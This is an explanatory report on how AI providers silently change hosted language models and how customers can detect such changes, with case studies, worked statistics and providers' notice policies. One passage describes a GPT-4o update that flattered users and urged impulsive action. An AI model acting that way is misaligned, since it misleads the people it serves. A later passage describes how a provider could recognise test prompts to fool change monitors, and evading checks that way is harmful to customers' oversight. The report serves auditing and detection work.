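Providers can also store the weights with fewer digits, known as lower precision, which saves memory and computing time. The rounding slightly shifts the model's scores for the next word. Usually the same word still scores highest, but if two words were nearly tied, their order can flip, and the rest of the output may differ. Abraham and Bucknall looked at seven companies that host other firms' models and found that only one, Together AI, states the precision of each model.

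The serving software that runs the model on the chips can also change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists several factors at this level that can affect answers: the version of the chip maker's software, the choice of chip, the compiler's settings, and errors that send requests to badly configured servers.

Finally, the provider limits how long the model may reason before answering and how long the answer may be. If the shop's request doesn't set these limits, the provider's defaults apply, and the provider can change them.

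| Component | What the provider can change | Does pinning a snapshot fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model name | The snapshot behind an alias | Yes, unless the provider redirects the snapshot's own name |
| Routing | The model or servers that handle the request | The model, but not the servers |
| System prompt | Hidden instructions | No |
| Safety filters | What they block | No |
| Search and tools | Search results, conversion of files | No |
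| Weights | Further training, replacement | Yes |
| Numerical precision | Rounding of the weights | Only if the provider treats new rounding as a new snapshot |
| Serving software | Chips, compiler, settings | No |
| Reasoning and length | Default limits | No, but the customer can often set its own limits in each request |

Even the "yes" entries require customers to trust the provider. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that lets outsiders verify that the model it serves under a snapshot's name is the one it tested for safety. Replicate, a hosting company, offers a partial check. It identifies each deployment by a code computed from the deployment's contents, so a customer who records the code can later confirm that the contents are the same, although the code would not reveal a faulty chip.

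### Google and DeepSeek put new models behind old names

When Google sent requests for its March 2025 Gemini model to the May version, every answer from its API included a field naming the model version. In the thread *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a developer who had requested the March preview found the May name in that field. The day after the redirect, another developer reported in *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025) that answers from the separate free, experimental name still carried the March label. Software that reads only the text of the answer would miss this field. Customers could not detect the switch from their bills either, because Google kept the price the same, as 9to5Google reported.

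A month after the redirect, Google released another version, and Logan Kilpatrick of Google said it closed the gap where the May version had fallen behind the March one (Whitwam (2025), in *Google releases updated Gemini 2.5 Pro*). The developers who complained were therefore right about at least some of the losses.

Google still redirects old model names to newer models. On 8 October 2026 it announced that it was sending requests for "gemini-3.7-flash" to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and requests for "gemini-3.5-flash" to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Neither old name contains the word "latest".

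DeepSeek has done this more often. Between May 2024 and December 2025 it changed the model behind the name "deepseek-chat" ten times, including twice within one week in September 2025. It recorded every change in its changelog, but a developer who wanted to test a product after each one would have had to do so about every two months.

On 10 September 2026 DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1 Flash and announced that from 14 September it would send all requests for V4 Pro, its more expensive model, to V4.1 Flash and charge the lower Flash price until it launched a V4.1 Pro, for which it gave no date. DeepSeek told API users that V4.1 Flash had surpassed V4 Pro in performance, cost, speed and completion time, both in its own tests and in outside ones (TechNode, *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash*, 2026). It also had a commercial reason for the switch, since the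 new model let it serve more users at a lower cost.

Some customers did not want the cheaper model. The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026) describes two comments on Hacker News, a programmers' forum. One developer said that people who had validated a workflow on V4 Pro might not want to start testing it on V4.1 Flash in live use. Another, who ran education software, wrote that each new model follows safety instructions a little differently, so every change required another review of the content shown to pupils.

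DeepSeek then dropped the plan "in response to user demand" and kept V4 Pro available at its existing price. The four days' notice had given customers time to object, though not enough to retest a product. DeepSeek gave customers of the older V4 Flash no advance notice. It retired that model on 10 September, the day it announced the change, and began sending their requests to V4.1 Flash.

DeepSeek's record of this episode is unreliable. On 10 September The AI Downside quoted the original plan from the changelog. The changelog entry for that date now contains only the reversal, while DeepSeek's separate announcement still describes the V4 Pro redirect as going ahead. A changelog is much less useful as evidence if the provider rewrites old entries without dating the edits.

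### OpenAI and xAI changed how the model behaves

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI replaced the version of its GPT-4o model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The flattery came from training. OpenAI trains a model by scoring its answers to prompts in several ways and adjusting it to make high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks this score, combined with other changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept flattery in check. OpenAI's earlier, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much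 weight on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and went ahead. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. Late that night OpenAI edited the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

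OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. It called both this and the lack of detail in its release notes mistakes. The update affected ChatGPT, and OpenAI's account does not mention any change to its API snapshots. But in a product like the shop's, a model with the same fault might side with every customer who demanded a refund.

OpenAI could edit the system prompt in one evening because it is only text. This also makes it easy to misuse, since one person with access can rewrite a model's instructions for every user at once, while retraining the model takes a team and a lot of computing. Chauvin and colleagues report that Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, had three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt went live because of rogue employees or bad updates. They cite xAI's own statements, so the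 company did explain the incidents afterwards.

### Faults in Anthropic's servers

In April 2024 users complained that Anthropic's Claude 3 had become worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that every server loaded the same weights file, which never changed, and that "we don't see anywhere where drift could happen" (Willison (2024)). Events over the next year showed that a hosted model's behavior can change even when its weights stay the same.

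On 5 August 2025, a fault began to affect some requests for Claude Sonnet 4. The requests named the right model, but Anthropic's routing sent them to the wrong servers. Anthropic's later report, as reproduced in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), said the fault affected 0.8% of requests at first. It spread in late August and peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on the 31st. According to Chishti and colleagues, a separate bug inserted stray non-English characters into answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports three bugs in all.

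Anthropic opened an incident in the first week of September, about four weeks after the first fault began. In its public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic lists the dates and affected models and credits detailed user reports with helping to isolate the bugs. The reports were hard to interpret because the problem came and went. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, and the bugs overlapped in time but did not all affect the same models or the same share of requests, so two customers with identical code could disagree about whether Claude had become worse.

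Some users suspected that Anthropic was saving money by weakening the model at busy times. Anthropic denied ever doing so on purpose. Outsiders can't verify this, but stray characters in the middle of an answer look much more like a bug than a way to save money. Pinning a snapshot would not have helped, since the weights had not changed.

### Claude Code in 2026

Six months later Anthropic investigated new complaints, this time about its programming assistant, Claude Code. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traced them to three changes, none of which altered model weights.

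On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. It told users in an in-program message and later made the setting easier to find, but most kept the medium default. After users complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April.

A change on 26 March was meant to make the program discard Claude's earlier reasoning once when a user returned to a conversation after more than an hour, so that it had less text to process again. A bug made it discard the reasoning at every later step as well. Claude became forgetful and repeated itself, and because each request now differed from the stored copy, users probably also used up their allowance faster. Human review, automated review and several kinds of test missed the bug, and two unrelated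 experiments inside Anthropic made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April.

On 16 April Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between actions and normally 100 words in a final answer. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests and found that the line reduced performance by 3% in one of them. It removed the line on 20 April.

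Anthropic pointed out, accurately, that its API was unaffected. But the changes also reached the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building products on the same software. Developers who built on the toolkit depended on Anthropic's choices about reasoning, memory and instructions as well as on its model.

### Why providers made these changes, and when they told customers

| Change | Component | Reason | Disclosure |
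|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 24–25 April 2025 | Weights | Improvement | Within about a week |
| GPT-4o correction, 27 April 2025 | System prompt | Safety fix | By 2 May |
| Gemini redirect, 6 May 2025 | Name | Improvement | The same day |
| Grok on X, three times in 2025 | System prompt | Accidents and unauthorised edits | Afterwards |
| Claude servers, from 5 August 2025 | Routing and serving software | Accident | About a month later |
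| Claude Code, 4 March 2026 | Reasoning limit | Shorter waits and lower use | At the time |
| Claude Code, 26 March 2026 | Stored conversation | Cost saving that went wrong | Four weeks later |
| Claude Code, 16 April 2026 | System prompt | Improvement | One week later |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, 10 September 2026 | Name | Improvement and cost saving | The same day |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, planned for 14 September 2026 | Name | Improvement and cost saving | Four days ahead, then withdrawn |

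The table gives the providers' own reasons, and improvements are hard to separate from cost savings. DeepSeek's new model, for example, may well have been both better and cheaper. The correction to GPT-4o is the only safety fix. Like an urgent defence against spam, it could not have waited for a notice period to end.

In this group, only DeepSeek's V4 Pro customers heard about a change before it was due to happen. A duty to give notice could have covered the deliberate changes but not the faults, because Anthropic did not know about its bugs. For faults, customers depend on the provider finding the problem quickly and then publishing the dates.

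No entry falls under "never disclosed", because undisclosed changes rarely leave a record. Chishti and colleagues have a possible example. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to write a database function that passed all their tests one day and failed one of them the next, and they suspected a silent change to the infrastructure. But they used Claude's website and ran each prompt only three to five times, and identical requests can produce different answers even when nothing has changed. From outside, a developer can't tell whether a different answer comes from new weights, a new filter, a server fault or chance.

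### What two points per call cost

The shop uses four model calls for each email. The first sorts the email by type, the second extracts the order number and the complaint, the third picks a remedy from the shop's policy, and the fourth writes the reply and records any refund. Each call is correct 98% of the time, and a mistake in any call means the email is handled incorrectly.

If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all four calls are correct is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or 92.2%, so the shop mishandles 7.8% of its emails, about 3,105 a day. After an update, each call is correct only 96% of the time. The chance that all four are correct falls to 84.9%, and the shop mishandles 15.1% of its emails, about 6,026 a day, which is nearly twice as many as before.

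This estimate depends on the assumption that the four calls fail independently, but they may tend to fail on the same difficult emails. If they always fail on the same emails, the failure rate rises only from 2% to 4%, or 800 extra failures a day. If no two mistakes ever fall on the same email, it rises from 8% to 16%, or 3,200 extra. A real pipeline would lie somewhere in between.

As with the Gemini redirect, an update can make a model worse at one customer's tasks while raising its overall score. Chishti and colleagues cite research on such tasks, called "negative flips".

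The shop gets no error message because an API reports an error only when it fails to deliver an answer, for instance because the model name does not exist or the servers are full. Suppose a customer writes about order 4817 and the model returns 4871. The API reports success. The shop's software checks that the answer has the right format and that the order exists, and the answer passes both checks because 4871 is another customer's order number. The third call then picks a sensible remedy for the wrong order, and the fourth writes a polite reply.

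Mistakes in format are easier to catch. When Chishti and colleagues tested several Claude models, one wrapped its answers in extra data and another wrote JavaScript when the prompt called for Python. Errors like these usually stop the shop's software at once, and somebody investigates the same day. The shop discovers the wrong order number only when a customer complains or an accountant finds a refund that nobody requested. Checking 100 answers from one call by hand would find four mistakes on average instead of two, a difference that chance often produces.

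If an employee needs five minutes to fix each mishandled email, the extra failures create about 243 hours of work a day for the shop, or the work of 30 full-time staff.

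## Detecting a model change from outside

Comparing enough answers from before and after a suspected change often shows whether the provider changed something, though a single wrong order number does not. Researchers have been developing such comparisons since 2023, and the cheapest now cost less than a dollar a year.

### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, tested the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, on the same questions. GPT-4's results changed substantially in those three months, with some getting worse and others improving.

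| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from others | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Writing code that runs as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Questions that need several searches | 1.2% | 37.8% |

On the prime numbers GPT-3.5 went the other way, from 49.6% to 76.2%.

The first version of the study tested only primes, and GPT-4's accuracy appeared to fall even further. GPT-4 recognised 97.6% of 500 primes in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many readers concluded that the model had become less capable.

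*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* disputed that reading with a test of 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March model almost always answered "prime" and the June model almost always answered "composite", and neither really checked for divisors. Further training had probably changed the model's preferred guess, which lowered its score on a test made up of primes.

The final version of Chen and colleagues' paper added 500 composites, which gave the figures in the table. A model that nearly always answers "composite" would score about 50%, as the June model did. The March score is too high for guessing alone. If the March model still recognised 97.6% of the primes, it must have classified about 70% of the composites correctly. The composites were drawn at random, so many were even or ended in 5, whereas the critics had removed every number with a factor below 30. The March model could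 probably spot the easy cases and guessed at the hard ones. The June model skipped the step-by-step working that the prompt asked for, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. The critics were right that changed behaviour does not prove lost ability, but customers with the old prompt still got worse answers.

In March, GPT-4 solved 26 of 50 programming problems with code that ran as delivered. In June it solved only 5, because it had started to wrap its code in formatting marks, which made the automatic checker reject it. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June model solved 35. Its code had improved, but a product that ran its answers directly would have broken.

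The study measured what a customer could lose or gain by moving from one snapshot to the next, as customers who use an alias do without choosing to. It did not detect a silent update, because OpenAI sold the two snapshots under separate names.

### What a test has to decide

A model's reply to a request is drawn from a probability distribution over possible answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore treated detecting a change as a standard statistical problem of testing whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution. One set comes from the API today, and the other comes from the same API at an earlier date or, for an open-weight model, from a copy that the tester runs.

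The tester first chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate, usually 5%. The test's power is the share of real changes it catches at that rate.

Comparing answers word for word does not show whether a model has changed, because an unchanged model can also give different answers. When Chen and colleagues put the same opinion survey to GPT-3.5's March snapshot twice, 2.8% of the answers differed, and for the June snapshot the figure was 7.0%. The 27% that changed between the snapshots has to be compared with those figures. Setting a model to always choose its most likely next word does not remove the problem. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used this setting with 100 questions, and the answers from several API services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the same two models.

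### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. It measures something customers care about, but it needs many questions to detect a small change. Suppose the first of the shop's four model calls falls from 98% correct to 96%. The shop needs about 1,140 checked answers from before the change and the same number from after it to have an 80% chance of noticing the drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

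Some model changes barely affect test scores. Cai and colleagues compared models with compressed copies that stored the weights at lower precision. On a large general-knowledge test, Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% and its compressed copy scored 77.84%. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the compressed copy scored higher than the original. A provider could save money by switching to the compressed model without notice, and a tester with an ordinary budget would probably miss the change.

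### Comparing sampled texts

Gao and colleagues' test compares two sets of answers to the same prompt, and it doesn't require knowing the correct answer. It counts the positions at which two answers have the same word, so "Your order has shipped" and "Your parcel has shipped" agree at three positions out of four. The test averages these counts over pairs within the first set, pairs within the second set, and pairs with one answer from each. If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages should be about equal.

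The test statistic is based on the average number of positions at which two answers agree. It adds the averages within each of the two sets and subtracts twice the average across them. If answers agree at an average of 12 positions within each set but only 10 across the sets, the result is 12 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 4. If nothing has changed, the statistic should be close to zero.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test caught a median of 77.4% of the changes that Gao and colleagues made to open-weight models, such as compressing the weights or adding a hidden watermark to the text. It caught the mildest compression much less often.

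They then tested 31 endpoints (each a model as served by one company) at nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Every Perplexity endpoint failed, and the answers from one differed from the real Llama 3 8B's as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed anything that might alter the answers. Each test cost less than $1. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, which passed every test, but the researchers did not share the results with any of the companies before publication.

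Other methods compare writing style. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) could tell different models apart by comparing the distributions of features such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary. Style seems to be little help in detecting compression. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the writing of compressed models from that of the originals, but the classifiers were right only about half the time, no better than chance.

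### Comparing the probabilities of the first word

Before a model writes a word, it assigns a probability to every candidate, and some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely ones. These probabilities contain much more information than the word itself. For example, a model may write "Hello" both before and after a change, even though the probability of "Hello" has fallen from 61% to 50%.

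*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for detecting model changes through an API. The test sends a single letter, "x", and requests one token, which is a word or piece of a word. The API returns the log probability (the natural logarithm of the probability) of each of the most likely first tokens. These values vary slightly between requests even when the model stays the same, partly because the provider processes many customers' requests together and the mixture affects the calculation, so the test compares averages over several requests.

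Let a₁ be the average log probability of the first token in the first set of requests and b₁ its average in the second set, and so on for all n tokens that appear in either set. The test statistic S is the average gap:

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

If a token is missing from one reply's list, the test gives it the lowest value in that list, because its true value can't be higher.

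Suppose a customer sends "x" four times on Monday and four times on Tuesday, and the API returns two tokens each time.

| Token | Monday | Average | Tuesday | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | −0.48, −0.50, −0.50, −0.52 | −0.50 | −0.68, −0.70, −0.70, −0.72 | −0.70 | 0.20 |
| "It" | −1.18, −1.20, −1.20, −1.22 | −1.20 | −0.88, −0.90, −0.90, −0.92 | −0.90 | 0.30 |

S is (0.20 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.25. To find out whether chance could produce a gap this large, a permutation test mixes the eight replies together, splits them at random into two groups of four, and calculates S again. If Monday and Tuesday were alike, the real split should look like any other. Of the 70 ways to split eight replies into two groups of four, only the real split and the same split with the days swapped give an S of 0.25 or more. The p-value is 2/70, or 2.9%, which is below 5%, so the customer concludes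 that something changed.

### Accuracy and cost

To compare detection methods, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models. Some alterations were drastic and others tiny, such as a single step of further training. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect method has an AUC of 1.

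| Method | What it sends | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | The letter "x" | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Benchmark | 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Sampled texts | 25 prompts with longer answers | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices and one round of questions an hour. Each test then uses replies gathered over many hours.

The sampled-text method did worse here than in Gao and colleagues' own tests, largely because many of these alterations are much smaller. The gap in accuracy between the first two methods is within the margin of error, with 95% intervals of 0.864 to 0.958 for the probabilities and 0.802 to 0.944 for the benchmark. Chauvin and colleagues also designed the comparison themselves, though the difference in cost is too large to be an artefact of the design. An earlier project, DailyBench, ran a benchmark on five models four times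 a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

All three methods struggled with LoRA, a cheap form of further training that moves the weights much less than ordinary training does.

### Four months of monitoring

Chauvin and colleagues then sent "x" once an hour to 189 endpoints at 10 providers for more than four months. Each hour they compared the latest 24 replies with the 24 before them. They had no record of the real changes to check against, so they set a strict threshold and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

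The alarm went off 37 times, on 29 endpoints at seven providers, and 34 of these suspected changes were to open-weight models. Anyone can inspect an open-weight model, but customers can't tell from the weights which version a hosting company is running today.

Alarm rates differed greatly between providers. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure had three alarms in 11.3 years of combined tracking, or about 0.3 per endpoint per year. The other seven providers had 34 alarms in 31.5 years, or about 1.1 per endpoint per year. At the higher rate, OpenAI's 19 endpoints would have produced about seven alarms, but they produced none. This is good evidence that OpenAI made no changes to those models large enough to trigger the alarm.

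Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not answer. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Some alarms may be trivial. One at the hosting company Chutes probably reflected a superficial change in how the software turns tokens into text.

The strict alarm also misses real changes. The gap of 0.25 in the worked example was statistically significant but far below 1.0, a level at which the typical token's probability has changed by a factor of about 2.7. When a fault affects only some requests, the unaffected ones dilute the shift. If faulty servers handled 16% of requests, as at the peak of Anthropic's 2025 routing fault, and shifted the average for those requests by 3.0, S would be only about 0.5. A gradual rollout could go undetected for the same reason. If a provider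 moved a tenth of its traffic to a new model each day, the same shift of 3.0 would arrive in daily steps of about 0.3.

The method also needs an API that returns probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to models from more than 60 providers, returned them. Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon's Bedrock returned none in March 2025, according to Cai and colleagues. Providers can also make the test more expensive by requiring longer output. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models for requests made through OpenRouter, but not for those made through OpenAI's own API.

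### A method without probabilities

In 2026 Chauvin and colleagues published a test for model changes that uses only the model's output text. It relies on inputs for which two words are almost equally likely to come first in the reply. When the model is set to choose its most likely word, it sometimes starts with "The" and sometimes with "A", because tiny variations in the calculation decide which word ranks higher. Even a small change to the model usually breaks the tie, after which the model always starts with the same word.

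Inputs that get varying replies are easy to find. The tester sends short random inputs three times each and keeps those that produce different words. Five of these are enough for monitoring. The tester collects 50 replies to each as a reference, then three new replies to each at every check. Three replies to a single input are not enough, because if two words are equally likely, all three replies will be the same a quarter of the time even when nothing has changed.

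On altered open-weight models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year. The next-best method that also uses only text output, a version of the sampled-text test, reached 0.88 at $67 a year.

A search of 131 endpoints at 34 providers found tied inputs on up to 78% of them. In a separate trial, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. That is nearly three times the average rate in the earlier monitoring, but the two rates are hard to compare because the trial was short and favoured cheap endpoints.

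Together AI's changelog independently confirms one of the eight changes. On 29 January the company redirected requests for Mistral 7B to a different model, Ministral 3 14B. Two others, at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, may reflect a similar swap of a DeepSeek model. The remaining five have no public explanation. The researchers counted a change only if the replies had been stable for at least four days before it and stayed different for at least four days after, so a fault that a provider fixed within three days would not appear.

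### Testing resellers

Some customers buy access through a reseller, which passes their requests on to the model provider. A reseller can profit by charging for an expensive model and serving a cheap one. This fraud is easier to detect than a provider's own changes, because the tester can compare the reseller's responses with those from the official API.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to three unofficial resellers. One sold answers under the names GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini that differed from the official models' answers to mathematics and science questions. According to the study, passing the test does not prove that a reseller is honest, because the test covers only the prompts the researchers sent.

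*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper test, which asks a model to pick a number, letter, colour or other item from a short list. Models pick some items more often than others even when the choice should be random, and the pattern differs from model to model. Five such questions, asked 50 times each, distinguished 16 current models from one another, including models from the same family. For the four models studied most closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time. Each audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, after a one-time cost of $0.06 to $0.96 to collect reference answers.

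Miao and colleagues also changed only the settings around a model, such as the system prompt or the degree of randomness. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of its audits after minor changes, but GPT-6 Sol failed every audit after major ones, even though it was the genuine model. A customer who accuses a reseller of fraud based on this test alone may therefore be wrong.

### What an alarm leaves open

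None of the tests described so far can show what caused a change. An alarm gives the customer only an approximate date and a reason to ask the provider.

An alarm also doesn't show whether the change matters to a particular customer. Chauvin and colleagues' method can detect a single step of further training, which few customers would notice. In Gao and colleagues' data, differences in the text explained only about 39% of the variation in the size of coding accuracy differences. Average accuracy, on the other hand, can understate a change. GPT-4's score on the medical questions fell by 4.2 points between March and June 2023, but 12.2% of its answers changed, because the new version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones.

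The shop can deal with this by combining two tests. It can run a cheap monitor every hour and keep about 1,140 old emails whose order numbers its staff have already checked. When the monitor raises an alarm, the shop sends those emails through the model again, and its software compares the results with the known numbers, so staff don't have to check the emails again.

Changes are harder to detect when they don't affect the test questions. A provider could recognise a well-known benchmark, or a prompt that is just "x", and send it to the original model while everyone else gets a cheaper one. When Cai and colleagues simulated a provider that took 20% of its answers from a compressed model, the sampled-text test did no better than chance. They showed that such evasion is possible, but not that any provider does it. Chauvin and colleagues argue that a provider caught doing so would suffer more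 than one that had failed to announce an update. Customers can protect themselves by testing with their own past requests, which look like ordinary traffic, if their contract with the provider allows it.

A test that checks only the first word also misses changes that appear later in the answer, such as a lower limit on its length. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) covers a related setting, the amount of reasoning a customer requests and pays for.

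### How a provider could prove what it serves

Only the provider can remove the need to guess whether a model has changed. The simplest way is to publish a hash, a code like the one Replicate computes from the contents of each deployment. The hash would not reveal secret weights, and computing it takes almost no computing power, but customers still have to trust that the provider runs the file whose hash it publishes.

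A cryptographic proof that a particular answer came from a particular model removes that need for trust. The provider's computers produce the proof, and anyone can check it without seeing the weights. But producing proofs takes a lot of computation. Gao and colleagues cite a system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image-recognition model. A newer system, zkLLM, takes several minutes for a language model with 13 billion parameters, according to Chauvin and colleagues, and each proof is about 200 kilobytes. The shop makes 160,000 model calls a day, so at three minutes per proof, proving them all would keep 333 machines busy around the clock. A lighter technique called TOPLOC needs far less computation, but it also needs the provider's cooperation.

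Hardware can help detect a model change with less computation. Some recent chips have a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that the computer's operator cannot tamper with. The chip computes a hash of the software and weights it loads and signs the hash with a key from the manufacturer. The customer then checks the signature. Cai and colleagues measured the computing overhead on one Nvidia H100 chip running Llama 3 8B.

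| Measure | Requests at once | Without sealing | With sealing | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% longer |
| Wait for the first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% longer |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15% fewer |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 3% fewer |

The last row matters most to providers because they serve many customers at once and charge by the token. A loss of 3% is small, though a model spread over many chips might lose more.

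Customers would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. They would also need something to compare the signed hash with, so Cai and colleagues conclude that the serving software would have to be open source and that providers would need a way to distribute or verify their models' hashes. A signed hash would immediately expose a swapped or compressed model, but not a bug in the approved software, because the buggy software's hash would still match the approved one.

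## What model providers promise about versions and changes

Outside tests can detect a change to a hosted model only after it has happened, so customers depend on the provider's promises to prepare for one. Most of these promises are in documentation, including Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Mistral's *Model lifecycle policy* and similar pages from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, whose Azure cloud hosts OpenAI's models. DeepSeek announces retirements one at a time in its changelog.

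### Notice periods and fixed versions

| Company and date of its policy | Versions and aliases | Minimum notice before retirement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Customers can pin dated snapshots | 6 months; 3 months for specialised and image models; as little as 2 weeks for previews |
| Anthropic, December 2026 | Customers can pin snapshots; aliases move to newer ones | 60 days for publicly released models |
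| Google, July 2026 | Stable names "usually don't change"; "latest" aliases move after two weeks' notice by email | No figure for stable models; 2 weeks for previews |
| Mistral, undated | Customers can pin a numbered version; aliases switch automatically | 6 months; 1 month for previews, experimental models and other companies' models |
| DeepSeek, September 2026 | Old names often lead to newer models | Varies case by case |
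| Microsoft Azure, July 2025 | At least 30 days' notice before upgrading a preview model | 60 days for generally available models |

A preview is a model that a provider releases for early use and may withdraw quickly. OpenAI advises against building critical products on previews unless the customer can switch models at short notice. It also says it may shorten any of its notice periods for safety or compliance reasons.

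Anthropic and Microsoft also set minimum lifetimes for models. Anthropic lists 9 November 2027 as the earliest retirement date for Claude Fable 5.2, and Microsoft keeps generally available models on Azure for at least 365 days from launch. A minimum lifetime is more useful than a notice period to a business choosing a model, because the business knows from the start how long, at minimum, it can use the work it puts into adapting to that model.

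Pinning protects a customer only from changes to aliases. Mistral warns that an alias can bring "silent updates in model behavior and pricing". OpenAI's retirement policy sets no notice period for moving an alias or for updating the model behind a name. On 10 February 2026, for example, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.2 Instant in ChatGPT and the API while it was making the change.

Google's promise of two weeks' notice by email is hard for outsiders to check. On 19 May 2026 Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash and switched the alias "gemini-flash-latest" to it. To keep its promise, Google would have had to email customers about the switch two weeks before releasing the model. It may have done so, but its changelog does not mention the switch before 19 May.

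Cloud hosts set their own schedules for retiring models. Anthropic tells customers of Amazon's Bedrock, which hosts models from many companies, to check Amazon's retirement dates instead of Anthropic's. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku on its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon listed it until 10 September, according to Abraham and Bucknall. Amazon kept one of Cohere's models for 11 months after Cohere had retired it. When a developer retires a model, customers can therefore sometimes buy it from a cloud host for a while, though the host's filters and settings may differ.

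### When companies gave less notice

OpenAI's list of upcoming retirements had 34 entries in November 2026, and 27 of them met its notice policy. Four clearly did not. On 14 October, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller "mini" versions on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice, but the policy requires six for ordinary dated snapshots like these. The other three entries are speech models with about 14 weeks' notice, which is enough only if OpenAI counts them as specialised.

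OpenAI gave no reason for the shorter period and cited no safety concern. An August copy of its *Deprecations* already set minimum notice periods. In late October, someone complained in a thread title on OpenAI's developer forum that the shutdown came "without required notice".

The short notice is hardest on customers who have fine-tuned one of these models. Their fine-tuned version shuts down on the same day as the original, and OpenAI is also closing its self-service fine-tuning. Existing customers cannot start new training jobs after 6 January, eight days before the shutdown. Kim's study of code changes showed that moving off a fine-tuned model takes far more new code than moving a product that only sends written instructions.

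All 11 retirement notices in Anthropic's published history gave at least the 60 days it promises, but the notice periods have become shorter. Two notices in the first half of 2025 gave about six months, while the last six gave 60 to 62 days. A customer who planned around six months' notice would now have about a third of that time.

Mistral's policy promises at least a month's notice before it retires any kind of model. But on 29 September 2026 it deprecated OCR 4.0, which reads text from documents, and an experimental model called Leanstral 1.5, and both were due to retire the next day.

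DeepSeek's longest notice shows why the length of a notice period can mislead. On 24 April 2026, DeepSeek announced that the names "deepseek-chat" and "deepseek-reasoner" would stop working on 24 July. Both names already pointed to the new V4 Flash, so customers had three months to change a line of code but no time to test the new model before their requests went to it. When DeepSeek launched the final version of V4 Pro in August, it again kept the model names unchanged.

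### Google's stable names

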